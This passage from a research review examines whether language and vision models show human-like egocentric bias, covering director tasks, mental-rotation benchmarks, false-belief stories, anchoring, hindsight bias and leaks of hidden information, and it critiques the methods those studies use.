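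The prompt doesn't settle whether the director knows about the hidden block, or whether the answer to "Which number will you move?" has to be what the director meant. To test the first ambiguity, Guo and colleagues replaced the visibility question with one asking which blocks the director knew about. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna still chose the hidden block in 36 to 47% of the replies in which they had just left it out of the blocks the director knew about. So a belief that the director knew about the block can't explain these choices. Such a belief might explain more of the errors of the other three GPT models, which chose the hidden block in at most 5% of such replies. Qwen gave the director's knowledge as its reason in only 16 of its 800 traces with the visibility question.

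Guo and colleagues then removed both ambiguities by telling the models, in one added sentence, that the director doesn't know about blocks it can't see, so its words refer only to blocks it can see. Fewer than 1% of any model's replies then paired a correct report with a hidden-block choice, compared with 11 to 83% for the six GPT models before. Hidden-block choices of any kind fell to at most 7.9% for the GPT models and Qwen. The visibility question also lost nearly all its effect. On three GPT models, it changed hidden-block choices by at most 3 percentage points, compared with 38 to 81 under the basic prompt.

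The sentence didn't make all the models good at the task. The GPT models chose the right block in 53 to 96% of replies, and most of their other choices went to the visible block with the largest number on it, as if "largest" referred to the number. GPT-6 Luna also became less accurate about what the director could see. This model is unusually sensitive. Even an irrelevant sentence about how a program drew the picture lowered its share of correct reports with hidden-block choices by 13 points, compared with about 73 points for the relevant sentence.

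A model that couldn't use the director's view should have kept failing after the prompt clarified the request, so these results favour ambiguity as the explanation. But the added sentence may do more than remove an ambiguity, because it also states the conclusion a listener would normally have to draw, which is to leave out whatever the director can't see. The model then only has to follow a rule, and adults also do much better with a rule than with a director. Success with the added sentence therefore doesn't show that a model would reach the same conclusion without it.

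People keep making errors even after a similar explanation, as in Keysar and colleagues' candle experiment. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020), in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, told participants outright that the director didn't know about the hidden objects and so couldn't ask for them. Participants who heard only this chose the hidden object in 55.8% of critical trials, compared with 5.5% for those who also got a worked example showing which torch the director must mean by "the short torch". Misunderstood instructions can't explain all of these errors, because participants in both groups kept making them after their first correct choice, at rates of 51% without the example and 9% with it.

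One sentence nearly eliminates the models' error, but this doesn't show that people have the deeper problem, because the conditions differed. The participants heard the explanation once and then followed 128 instructions, with about four seconds for each, while the models received it with every request. For a fairer comparison, a tester could state the constraint at the start of a long conversation and give the model dozens of harmless requests before a critical one.

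The main evidence for a real failure is the difference between the two versions of Question B. When the prompt included the visibility question, GPT-5.6 Terra said the director meant the hidden block in 8% of replies, but chose that block as the one to move in 91%. This suggests it could usually work out what the director meant. A robot that worked out what someone meant and then fetched something else would not help that person, whatever the cause of the mistake.

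When Terra was prompted to make a judgment about the director, the egocentric bias was small, so its error was probably that it didn't treat its own move as a response to the director's request. That is still a fault, but more practice at working out what the director can see wouldn't fix it.

### Why asking helped in an earlier test

Zhang and colleagues found instead that asking about visibility first made correct moves far more common. The two studies' results conflict even for the same model, GPT-5.5, which did much better with the question in the earlier test but fell from 93% correct to 80% in the later one.

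Guo and colleagues point to differences in the labels, the answers, the scenes and the wording, but say they can't tell from their data which of these determines the direction of the effect. Reasoning might matter too. Without it, the models in the earlier test may have had only the visibility question as a cue to consider the director. In the later test, where the models did reason, several did so well without the question that they had little to gain from it. Qwen's traces fit part of this explanation, since asking corrected most of its mistakes about what the director could see. But GPT-6 Luna had plenty of room to improve, and asking lowered its share of correct choices from 36% to 8%. Settling the matter would require running the same scenes with reasoning on and off and with both sets of prompts.

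Asking the questions doesn't explain why the models' reports differed from their moves in the earlier test, because the reports and moves came from separate prompts. The ambiguity objection does apply to that difference.

### Running the pair on one scene

Researchers should run any test that asks for a report a second time without that question. This check is also useful outside perspective-taking. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared the same points in conversations with and without a rating question, and found that asking a model how happy it was shifted the internal state they wanted to measure. Experiments with people could use the same check. In *Perspective Taking and Memory for Self- and Town-Related Information*, before the scored trials began, every participant had to point out an object that the director couldn't see. Guo and colleagues leave open whether questions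 like this change what people choose.

One of the scenes from Guo and colleagues has three blocks, numbered 1, 2 and 8. The partition hides block 2, which is the largest. Of the two blocks the director can see, block 1 is the larger. When the director says "move the largest block", the right answer is therefore 1. An answer of 2 is the hidden block, and an answer of 8 suggests that the model went by the numbers. A tester would then do the following:

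1. Send the scene with only the move question, several times, in a new conversation each time.
2. Send it equally often with the visibility question added, changing nothing else except the space for the extra answer, and mix the two kinds of call.
3. Count how often the model chooses block 2 under each prompt, whatever it reports about the director's view.
4. Repeat all of this with the sentence about what the director knows and refers to.

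Without the visibility question, GPT-5.6 Terra chose block 2 in two of its five replies to this scene. Suppose it chose block 2 in all five replies with the question. The tester could then attribute three of the five errors to the question, and only the other two could be evidence about how the model normally handles the director's view. Five replies to one scene are far too few for a conclusion, and over all the scenes Terra made this choice only 4% of the time without the question.

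With all 160 scenes, the four prompts gave these rates of hidden-block choices for GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Prompt | Without the visibility question | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.0% | 85.0% |
| With the added sentence | 2.1% | 1.3% |

With the basic prompt, asking the visibility question accounts for 81 points of the 85% error rate, and it has this effect only when the request is ambiguous. A tester who ran only the basic prompt with both questions would miss this and conclude that the model can't use another person's view. If all four error rates had been high, neither the visibility question nor the ambiguity could have explained the errors, and the tester would have had good reason to look for a fault in how the model sees the scene or uses the director's view.

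## Testing whether models can work out how things look from elsewhere

The director task mostly tests whether someone accounts for what the speaker can't see, while level-2 tasks test whether they can work out how things look to someone else. A model that gives the camera's view in a level-2 task may have failed in either of two ways.

If a model can turn a 6 upside down but still answers "6" when asked what the person opposite sees, it has failed to inhibit its own view. If it answers that the person sees something different but can't work out what, it has failed to transform its view into theirs. More training in considering other people might help with the first problem, but it wouldn't teach a model the rotation needed to solve the second.

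Testers can separate these failures by asking the model to rotate the same object with no other viewer present. They can also vary the angle between the two viewpoints, or offer several wrong answers. A model that has set aside the camera's view but can't transform the scene should avoid the answer that matches that view and guess among the others.

### How people do it

In *Similarities and differences in visual and spatial perspective-taking processes*, Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013) showed 64 students pictures of a man sitting in a room near a cube with a numeral on it. The man faced the same way as the viewer or was turned 60°, 120° or 180° away. One group judged which numeral he saw, and another judged whether it was to his left or right. The other two groups made Level-1 judgments, one about whether he could see the numeral and the other about whether it was in front of him.

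As the angle grew, students took steadily longer to judge how the numeral looked or which side it was on. The angle had no such effect on the Level-1 judgments. Errors were rare in all four groups. A second experiment with 32 students gave the same pattern of response times. Errors on Level-2 judgments also rose with the angle in that experiment, though accuracy stayed high.

The delays are short. In a similar task, *Monkey Do, Monkey See?* reports an average response time of 630 milliseconds when the two viewpoints matched, about 100 milliseconds more when the other person faced sideways, and 283 more when the two faced each other.

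People seem to work out how things look from elsewhere by imagining themselves in the other person's place. In *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking* (Surtees, Apperly and Samson, 2013), students turned their bodies on a swivel chair while a chin rest kept their heads still. The picture looked the same to them whichever way they sat, but the direction their bodies faced still affected how hard the perspective judgments were.

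### The rotating figure task

Prunty and colleagues gave a version of this task to the four OpenAI models that also did their director task. The models saw a room from above, with a person in the middle and a symbol on the floor that reads differently upside down, such as 6 or p. An arrow showed which way the person was facing, because the models had struggled to tell in a pilot. The table gives accuracy on the two Level-2 questions, by the angle between the person's viewpoint and the model's.

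| Question and model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which symbol do they see? GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| o3 | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |
| Is it on their left or right? GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 53% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 86% | 66% | 63% | 80% |
| o3 | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |

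GPT-4o-mini comes closest to the textbook egocentric pattern, with good accuracy when the viewpoints match and very poor accuracy when they are opposite. But a model that couldn't rotate the scene, and so answered from the picture as shown, would produce the same results.

The reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did best when the viewpoints nearly matched or were nearly opposite, and worst in between. People find 180° the hardest, so the models' better performance there suggests that they weren't rotating the scene as people do. Prunty and colleagues think the models used a mirroring rule that swaps left and right and turns a 6 into a 9 whenever someone faces the other way, which works at 180° but doesn't help at 90°.

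When the viewpoints nearly matched, GPT-4o gave the correct symbol only 31% of the time, even though repeating the symbol in the picture would usually have been right. It did better at the opposite viewpoint, as if it tended to invert symbols whether or not they needed it. On the left-right question, however, it mostly kept the camera's left and right. Asking only one of these questions would give a tester the wrong idea of how egocentric GPT-4o is.

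The dip at intermediate angles could also arise because the models misread which way the person is facing. A model that does this will get the person's view wrong however well it can rotate. In a control test, the models often misjudged which wall the person was facing, especially when the person faced a corner of the picture. The question is ambiguous in those trials, but even without them, o3 named the wall's colour correctly only 80% of the time.

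The Level-1 questions help here because they depend on the person's direction but need no rotation. When asked whether the person could see the symbol, o4-mini was right 98 to 99% of the time near 0° and 180°, but only 81 to 83% of the time in between. Misreading the direction therefore probably explains some of its Level-2 dip. o3's accuracy on the same question stayed between 75% and 79% at every angle, so the mirroring rule better explains its results.

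Prunty and colleagues also put two symbols on the floor and asked what the person saw on their left or right. A model that applied both halves of the mirroring rule should do well when the viewpoints are opposite. o3 scored 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4o scored 2%.

### A card and a toy monkey

FlipSet, Wang and colleagues' benchmark with a toy monkey behind a card, tests only the 180° case but covers far more models. It has 28 strings of letters and digits, each with the same four kinds of answer. For a card that reads "81", these are "18" (correct), "81" (the camera's view), "78" (a similar-looking string) and "87" (an unrelated one). The researchers put the answers in 12 orders, which makes 336 questions per model.

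The 103 models tested had between 1 and 90 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On average, they were right 8.96% of the time, when guessing would have scored 25%. The best model scored 33.9%. The models gave the camera's view in 75.88% of all answers, which made up about 83% of their errors. *4MT-VLM* (2026) cites a separate test of 43 models that also found a strong egocentric bias, while people scored 91%.

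Scores this far below chance mean that something made the models favor the string in the picture. If they had ruled it out and guessed among the other three answers, they would have scored about 33%.

A few models simply chose answer A. The published list of 12 answer orders puts the camera's view first in six, whereas a balanced list would put it first in three. A model that always answered A would therefore be right 25% of the time and give the camera's view 50% of the time, which are exactly the scores of the Falcon and OmniLMM models. Always choosing A can't explain the overall result, because on average the models gave the camera's view well over 50% of the time.

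The reasoning that some models wrote out shows how different their errors can be. DeepSeek-VL2 wrote that the monkey was looking at the back of the card, but that the number "doesn't change". When rotating "nod", OpenFlamingo-9B turned every letter correctly but kept the letters in their original order, so it answered "uop" instead of "pou". This second error is a mistake in the rotation and shows no sign of bias toward the camera's view.

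### Does the test show a failure to combine two abilities?

Wang and colleagues gave 24 of the models two further questions about the same pictures. One tested whether they could distinguish the monkey's view from the camera's, and they answered correctly 90.4% of the time. The other asked for the rotation without involving the monkey's perspective, and they scored 26.1%, barely above chance. On the original question, which requires both abilities, they scored 10.3%.

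Models that were better at rotation also did better on the original question (r = 0.746), but scores for recognizing that the views differed were almost uncorrelated with scores on the original question (r = 0.010). The second correlation is limited evidence because most models scored near the top when asked whether the views differed. They may have done so without considering what the monkey sees. Every string in the set changes when turned, so a model that always answered that the monkey sees something different would presumably get a perfect score.

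Wang and colleagues conclude that models have both abilities but can't combine them. Their argument uses a product test. If a model needs to know that the views differ and also needs to rotate the string, and these succeed or fail independently, then

expected accuracy = accuracy on whether views differ × accuracy on rotation

For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, this gives 1.000 × 0.505 = 0.505. Its actual score was 0.339, about a third lower. The score fell below the product for 22 of the 24 models, with a median shortfall of 52.3%.

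The trouble with this test is that the rotation score includes lucky guesses. Suppose Qwen can really rotate a share *k* of the strings and guesses evenly among the four answers for the rest. Then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.505

and so *k* = 0.34. Now suppose that, when the question is about the monkey, Qwen doesn't guess at the strings it can't rotate but repeats what is on the card. It would then get 34% right, almost exactly its actual score of 33.9%. Qwen needn't have any difficulty combining the two abilities. It only needs a different fallback when it gets stuck.

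The same correction lowers the prediction for InternVL2.5-38B from 0.514 to 0.35, against an actual score of 0.310. Across all 24 models, an average rotation score of 26.1% implies that they could rotate only about 1.5% of the strings without guessing, so their 10.3% on the monkey question is no longer a shortfall. The correction assumes that models guess evenly on the rotation question, and they may not. It would help to know how often they repeat the string on the card even when the question is only about rotating it.

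Most of these models can hardly rotate a string, so their errors are poor evidence that they fail to inhibit the camera's view. The repeated strings still show that the models usually fall back on the picture, and one could reasonably call that a bias. But the benchmark's title, "Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models", suggests a stronger claim, and there is no sign that the picture overrides a correct answer the models could otherwise have given.

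### What would the monkey actually see?

The answer key also has a problem. It rotates each string by 180° in the plane of the card, which is right for a card lying flat on a table between two people. Surtees and colleagues describe the classic Level-2 test this way: a picture of a turtle on a flat card looks upside down to the person opposite. But in FlipSet, according to the paper, the card stands upright on the floor and the monkey faces its back.

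Someone behind an upright card would normally see its blank back. If the card were thin enough to see through, they would see the string mirrored, which often looks different from the string upside down.

| On the card | Turned 180° (the answer key) | Seen through from behind |
|---|---|---|
| d | p | b |
| q | b | p |
| nod | pou | bon, with the n backwards |
| 81 | 18 | 18, with the 1 backwards |

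For the card that reads "q", DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat answered "p" because the monkey was looking from the opposite side. The benchmark marks this wrong, but it would be right if the card were see-through. If the card had the same string printed on both sides, the right answer would be the string as it appears from the camera. The classic studies treat a card with different pictures on its two sides as a Level-1 test, which three-year-olds pass.

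This also weakens the product test. The rotation question specifies which transformation to make, but in the monkey question the model has to work out the transformation from a scene that doesn't call for rotation. A model could rotate strings perfectly when instructed to, correctly identify the card as upright, and still get most of the monkey questions wrong.

The answer key can't fully explain the results, since few people would assume a double-sided card, and models chose the camera's view three-quarters of the time. But when none of the answers fits the scene, it's hard to interpret a model's choice. Researchers could rerun the test with photographs of a card lying flat. They could also separately analyze strings like "81", which give the same digits under both readings. If models repeat the camera's view just as often on those strings, the key isn't the main problem.

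### Rotation with nobody watching

A test of transformation is cleaner without another viewer. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models pictures of household products on a turntable and asked how far each product had turned, or what it would look like after a given turn.

The best models could tell almost perfectly whether an object had turned, but they were much worse at working out the result of a turn. GPT-5.4 picked the right view after a stated rotation 37.5% of the time, compared with 87.2% for people. When three smaller open models had to choose an exact angle from a list, between 91.8% and 99.6% of their answers were 0°, 90° or 180°. They favoured these angles even without the pictures.

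These questions involve no one's view but the camera's, so the errors are failures at spatial transformation. They also make it more plausible that models use a mirroring rule in the rotating figure task, since a model that represents rotation mainly as half turns and quarter turns would have trouble with the angles in between. However, a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity sorted turns into small, medium and large more accurately than the models' own answers did, so the models pick up more information about the turns than they use.

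Models can have trouble even without a picture. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes a series of turns in words alone, so there is no camera view to set aside, and reports that Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 89% after two turns to 62% after five. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), scores on mental rotation by 90° ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model.

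### The newest models

FlipSet and the rotating figure task both tested models that are now well behind the frontier. *Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026) tested newer models and still found a large gap between people and the best model. Of all its spatial tasks, the perspective task had the widest gap, at 51 percentage points.

In *SpatialToM*, Yin, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in November, using scenes from a simulated home. In one task, the model sees another agent in a room and picks the picture that shows that agent's view. In another, it has to keep directions such as left and right consistent when the viewpoint changes.

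| Model | Picking the agent's view | Changing directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36% | 34% |

These models clearly can do some Level-2 perspective-taking, and the best of them do well on questions about directions. They are worse at recognising a whole view. The wrong options in that task are views from shifted positions or directions, so a model that makes a mistake hasn't necessarily chosen the camera's view.

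Yin and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra a written record of where the objects and cameras were, on a sample of 20 questions per task. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 90% on picking the agent's view, and from 75% to 100% on changing directions. The model seems to have trouble mostly with reading positions and directions from a picture. The original pictures were still in the prompt, so the written record shouldn't have helped this much if their pull had been the main problem. The coordinates would also have been of little use if the model couldn't transform a scene. *LeRF* (2026) reports a similar benefit from making the other viewpoint's coordinate frame explicit.

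With only 20 questions, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 86%. Written coordinates may also let a model calculate an answer that a person would get by imagining the scene. Even so, this weakness differs from that of the older models, which could barely turn a two-digit string upside down even when that was the whole task.

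## Testing false-belief judgments for a pull from the truth

False-belief stories avoid the spatial problems that complicate Level-2 tests, because they have no picture to misread and nothing to rotate. In the standard task, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and a second character moves it. The tester then asks where the first character will look. The reader knows where the object really is, so naming that place is an egocentric error.

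A question with one right answer can miss a bias too weak to change the answer. Suppose one reader is 95% sure the character will look in the original place, and another is only 60% sure because she keeps thinking of where the object is now. Both name the original place, so both pass. Asking for a probability reveals the difference but not its cause, since a reader might also say 60% because she thinks people are forgetful. To find out whether knowing the object's new location lowers the probability, a tester has to compare these readers with others who know that the object has moved but not where.

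### The violin story

*The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) makes this comparison with a story about a girl called Vicki. She puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin, then rearranges the four containers in the room so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants gave the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Three groups read slightly different versions:

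- The ignorance group read that Denise moved the violin to "another container".
- The knowledge-plausible group read that she moved it to the red container, which ended up in the blue one's old place.
- The knowledge-implausible group read that she moved it to the purple container, which ended up somewhere else.

Vicki has the same false belief in every version, so any difference between the groups should come from what the participants knew. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave Vicki a 34% chance of looking there first, compared with 23% in the ignorance group. They gave her a 59% chance of going to the blue container, compared with 71%. In the adjustment formula, with 100% as the participants' own view and 23% as the uninformed one, the residual bias is 11/77, or 0.14.

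Knowing that the violin was in the purple container made no significant difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's knowledge affects their judgment when they can also think of a reason for the character to act in line with it. Vicki might go to the red container because it stands where she left her violin, but she has no such reason to try the purple one. The evidence for this conclusion is limited because the ignorance group gave the purple container only about 2%, and a small effect may be hard to detect in ratings that close to zero.

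### Larger replications

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times with 3,074 people in all. The difference in ratings of the red container between the knowledge-plausible and ignorance groups ranged from slightly below zero to 11 points. It was clearly significant in two experiments and borderline in a third. Pooling all seven gave an effect of *d* = 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original study, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. With about 50 people per group, the original study had only a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20.

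The one replication that matched the original 11-point difference also gives the best reason to doubt how that difference has been interpreted. A fourth group read that Denise rearranged the containers but nothing about her moving the violin. This group gave the red container 29%, which did not differ significantly from the 33% given by people who knew the violin was in it. People who knew it was in the purple container gave the red one 31%. The ignorance group gave it a lower rating, 22%. So in this experiment, knowing that the violin was in the red container probably didn't raise the ratings.

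Other attempts have had mixed results. *Replication of 'The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs'* (Bridgers and Frank) found no significant effect of knowledge among 225 people. *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (Farrar and Ostojić, 2018) found a significant effect in three experiments with 1,308 people. The pooled estimate for human characters was *d* = 0.31.

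Farrar and Ostojić also tested whether people are less biased about characters who are unlike them, which might have explained the weaker replications. One character was a dog looking for a ball. To stop participants from reasoning that the dog could smell the ball, they put the dog outside and asked which window it would scratch at. In the largest experiment, knowing where the ball was raised participants' ratings of that location by 9 points for the dog, 10 for a person from another ethnic group and 13 for a person from their own. These effects did not differ significantly.

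The studies suggest that the bias exists but is small, usually a few percentage points. A tester who expects models to resemble people should therefore look for a shift of that size rather than the frequent errors people make in the director task.

### The same story for language models

Yongsatianchot gave the story to OpenAI models in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). The prompt renames the sisters and varies the object and colours, but keeps the four containers and much of the original wording. The study collected 270 replies from GPT-4o, 270 from GPT-4o-mini, and 270 from GPT-5 at each of three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the average chance of the character looking first where she left the object.

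| | Ignorance | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the original study | 71% | 59% (violin in red) |
| GPT-5 | about 100% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | about 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | between 12% and 35% | between 12% and 35% |

In every version, GPT-5 assigned nearly 100% to the original container and 0% to the true location, so it showed no measurable curse of knowledge. GPT-4o-mini did much worse, but mostly because it spread its percentages over the places where the object could be, as if the question were about the object rather than the character.

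GPT-4o did better when it knew where the violin was, the reverse of a curse of knowledge. Its average of 77% combines two very different kinds of reply. In some, it put 100% on the original container. In others, it put 100% on whichever container now stood in the original one's place, as if the character would remember the spot but not the colour. When the violin is in the red container, this second answer matches the true location and so looks egocentric. The version with the violin in the purple container helps to distinguish egocentric bias from remembering the spot, because a model that goes by the spot would still choose red.

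GPT-5's perfect score doesn't rule out the bias, because GPT-5 was certain of its answer even in the ignorance version. Knowing the truth didn't overturn that answer, but it might still sway a less certain judgment. People who didn't know where the violin was still gave the red container 23% because they weren't sure what Vicki would do, so knowing the location could shift their estimates. A better test would make the character unsure, for example by having her see her sister carry the violin towards two of the containers without seeing which one it went into. If GPT-5 rated the two equally when it didn't know where the violin was but favoured the correct one when it did, it would have the bias.

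A direct question about where someone will look may also be an easy test. Zhang found that when models had to speak and make choices for a character, facts hidden from the character still affected what it said and where it searched.

### Recognising a published test

GPT-5 may have done so well because it has seen this kind of story many times. Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how people would answer, and GPT-5 mentioned research findings in between 46% and 62% of its reasoning traces, such as studies in which 80 to 90% of people choose the original container. Such references are to be expected when the question is about human participants, so they don't prove that GPT-5 relied on the research when it answered for itself. It didn't copy the published percentages for this story, since it predicted 80 to 85% for the original container when people had given that container 59 to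 71%. It may have learned the usual answer to false-belief stories, that people look where they left things.

Researchers can test for such a habit by changing the story so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Ullman did this in 2023, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In a familiar version of the story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the familiar version but often failed to recognise that the transparent bag changed what the person believed. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues cite Ullman, along with Shapira and colleagues, as evidence that small changes to a story can make a model fail where it had succeeded.

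Those results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and newer ones may have trained on the altered stories. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new stories, two for each of seven kinds of alteration. They gave full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning and half marks for coming close. Two kinds of alteration were much harder than the other five.

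| Model | Five easier kinds (out of 10) | Two hardest kinds (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

In one of the hardest stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase before Adu returns. The flower was on the chest, not inside it, so Adu can presumably see at once that it is gone. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene.

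With its reasoning turned off, Claude got an easier story wrong, in which Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Claude answered that Jake now believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

In the transparent-bag and shoe-box stories, the models attribute a false belief to someone who knows the truth, which is the opposite of the curse of knowledge, where a reader attributes the truth to someone who doesn't know it. A model with a strong tendency to answer "where she left it" would show no bias on the violin story and fail some of the altered ones, and GPT-5 did both. But it also did well on most of the altered stories, so this tendency can't fully explain its performance. To measure the tendency in the violin story, a tester could add a version in which the character watches the whole move through a window. A model that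 still assigned 100% to the original container would be ignoring what she saw.

Recognising an experiment can also make a model look more human. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on models with and without naming the experiment in the prompt, and with either the textbook materials or invented ones. One was Asch's conformity experiment, in which people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone before them has given it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but did so in 83% of trials when it did. In some of these replies, it stated the right answer and then gave the group's answer instead. When the prompt named the experiment but used invented materials, the rate fell to 39%.

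The same design would work for the violin story. If a model's bias appeared or disappeared when the prompt named the experiment, or when the story no longer resembled the original, the first result would be weak evidence of how the model normally judges beliefs.

### Whether models adjust partway

Anchoring and adjustment predicts individual judgments partway between the two views, not just an average bias. The data from the original violin study fit small shifts by many participants better than large shifts by a few. If the 11-point average shift had come from one participant in seven forgetting Vicki's belief and putting 100% on the red container, with nobody else affected, the standard deviation of the ratings would have risen from 22 in the ignorance group to about 34 in the knowledge-plausible group, but it was only 25. GPT-4o's replies were often at one extreme or the other, and GPT-5's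 were at only one, so neither model shows much sign of stopping partway.

A percentage that a model writes may be less precise than the probabilities it uses to choose its next word. Trott and colleagues measured those probabilities in 41 open-weight models. In their passages, for example, John leaves a book in one place, it is moved to another, and the text ends with the unfinished sentence "John believes the book is in the". They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places. John saw the move in half the passages. In 14 of the models, the probabilities shifted reliably with what he had seen. The best models favoured the right place in 74.5% of passages, compared with 82.7% for people.

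This measure can detect a partial bias, but the passages always state where the object ended up. A model that only slightly favours the correct answer may be biased toward the object's actual location, or it may have failed to track who saw what. Adding an ignorance version, as in the violin story, would distinguish these explanations. The last sentence would need the same wording in both versions, because both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "thinks" than after "looks in".

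The clearest test for partial adjustment in a model uses anchoring on arbitrary numbers. This is only analogous to anchoring on one's own view, but it shows whether a model ever gives an answer between a starting value and the estimate it would otherwise give. Bose scored gpt-oss-120B on an index where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the model repeated the number as its estimate. People score about 0.49.

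On general-knowledge questions, the model's median was exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, depending on the rest of the prompt. The model seems to have ignored the number when it knew the answer and repeated it when it didn't. Bose points out that repeating it may be rational, since the prompt contains no other information about an invented quantity. People who know something about the answer fall between these two extremes, because the number still influences them. The experiment had no questions about which the model had partial knowledge, so it can't show whether the model would behave like people in that case.

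Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did get some values in between. When the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B gave a single estimate after seeing a random number, its average index was about 0.95. The index fell to 0.34 when the model gave five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. An average of five guesses can land between two values even if every guess is close to one or the other, so the model may not have adjusted partway.

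### Judging what one would have predicted

Hindsight bias is a form of the curse of knowledge in which people who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Jhang tested the model for this bias with 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one conversation, the model rated how likely an outcome was. In another, it was told that the outcome had happened, but to set this aside and predict from the situation alone.

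If a model gives a glass that falls off a table an 80% chance of breaking, hindsight bias might lead it to say 90% after learning that the glass broke. In the experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings all tended to give lower ratings than before. The drop was small, with cautious estimates between 0.3 and 2.4 points. Jhang treats it as descriptive rather than confirmed because the planned test was for a rise.

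Ratings below the original forecast look more like overcorrection than too little adjustment from the known outcome. The instruction to set the outcome aside may partly explain this, since ratings without it were 3.9 points higher for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting. Asking the same Gemini model for five weighted estimates instead of one also raised its hindsight score by 4.5 points, so the direction of such a small effect may depend on how the tester asks for the estimate.

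The comparison with people is also loose. A person in a hindsight study once didn't know the outcome and has to recover that earlier view. The models answered each question in a new conversation, with no earlier forecast to remember, so they were estimating what an uninformed judge would say. The situations came from a public dataset, which the models may have seen in training. The absence of hindsight bias here may not extend to other material. Jhang cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models judged clinical timelines.

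## Testing whether hidden information leaks into what a model says for someone else

A reader of the violin story only has to judge where someone else will look, but a model playing a game character has to speak as that character while its prompt contains things the character never saw or heard. People face a milder version of this problem whenever they describe something to a listener who knows less than they do.

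### When speakers try to keep a secret

Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006), in *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, had speakers describe objects such as a triangle to a listener. On the critical trials, the speaker could also see a larger triangle that was hidden from the listener. "The triangle" was enough to identify the object, and a speaker who said "the small triangle" revealed that there was a bigger one. Half the time, speakers were told to conceal what the hidden object was. They had a reason to try, because the listener could earn extra points by guessing it, as Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018) explain in *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*.

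Speakers gave the hidden object away more often when they were instructed to conceal it. These slips were fairly rare, averaging about 10% of descriptions on the critical trials in *Salient in the mind, salient in prosody* (Kaland, Krahmer and Swerts, 2011), compared with less than 1% when the hidden object had a different shape and the same size.

In their own version, with 42 Dutch-speaking students, the rates were much higher. Speakers used a size word that fitted the hidden contrast in 36% of descriptions when the other object was simply hidden, and in 52% when they also had to avoid revealing anything about it. For colour words, the rate rose from 56% to 69%. The rates may have been higher because every picture contained a contrast in size or colour.

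People often add words they don't need, so an extra adjective isn't always a leak. But if the instruction had only made speakers wordier, they should also have used more size words when the hidden object differed in colour. The instruction had no significant effect on their use of size words in that case.

Liersch and Wardlow Lane (2012), in *Can you keep a secret?*, found that speakers revealed the most when they had both an instruction and a financial reason to keep the information confidential. Insufficient adjustment can't easily explain this, since a reward should have made the speakers adjust more, as it may have done for the students guessing about colas.

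Kaland and colleagues explain the leaks with Wegner's theory of ironic processes. To avoid mentioning the large triangle, a speaker has to keep checking whether she is about to mention it, and the checking keeps it in her mind. This explanation is closer to contamination than to adjustment. Wardlow Lane's dissertation, *Not saying what's on your mind*, concludes that people who want to avoid mentioning something do best not to think about it.

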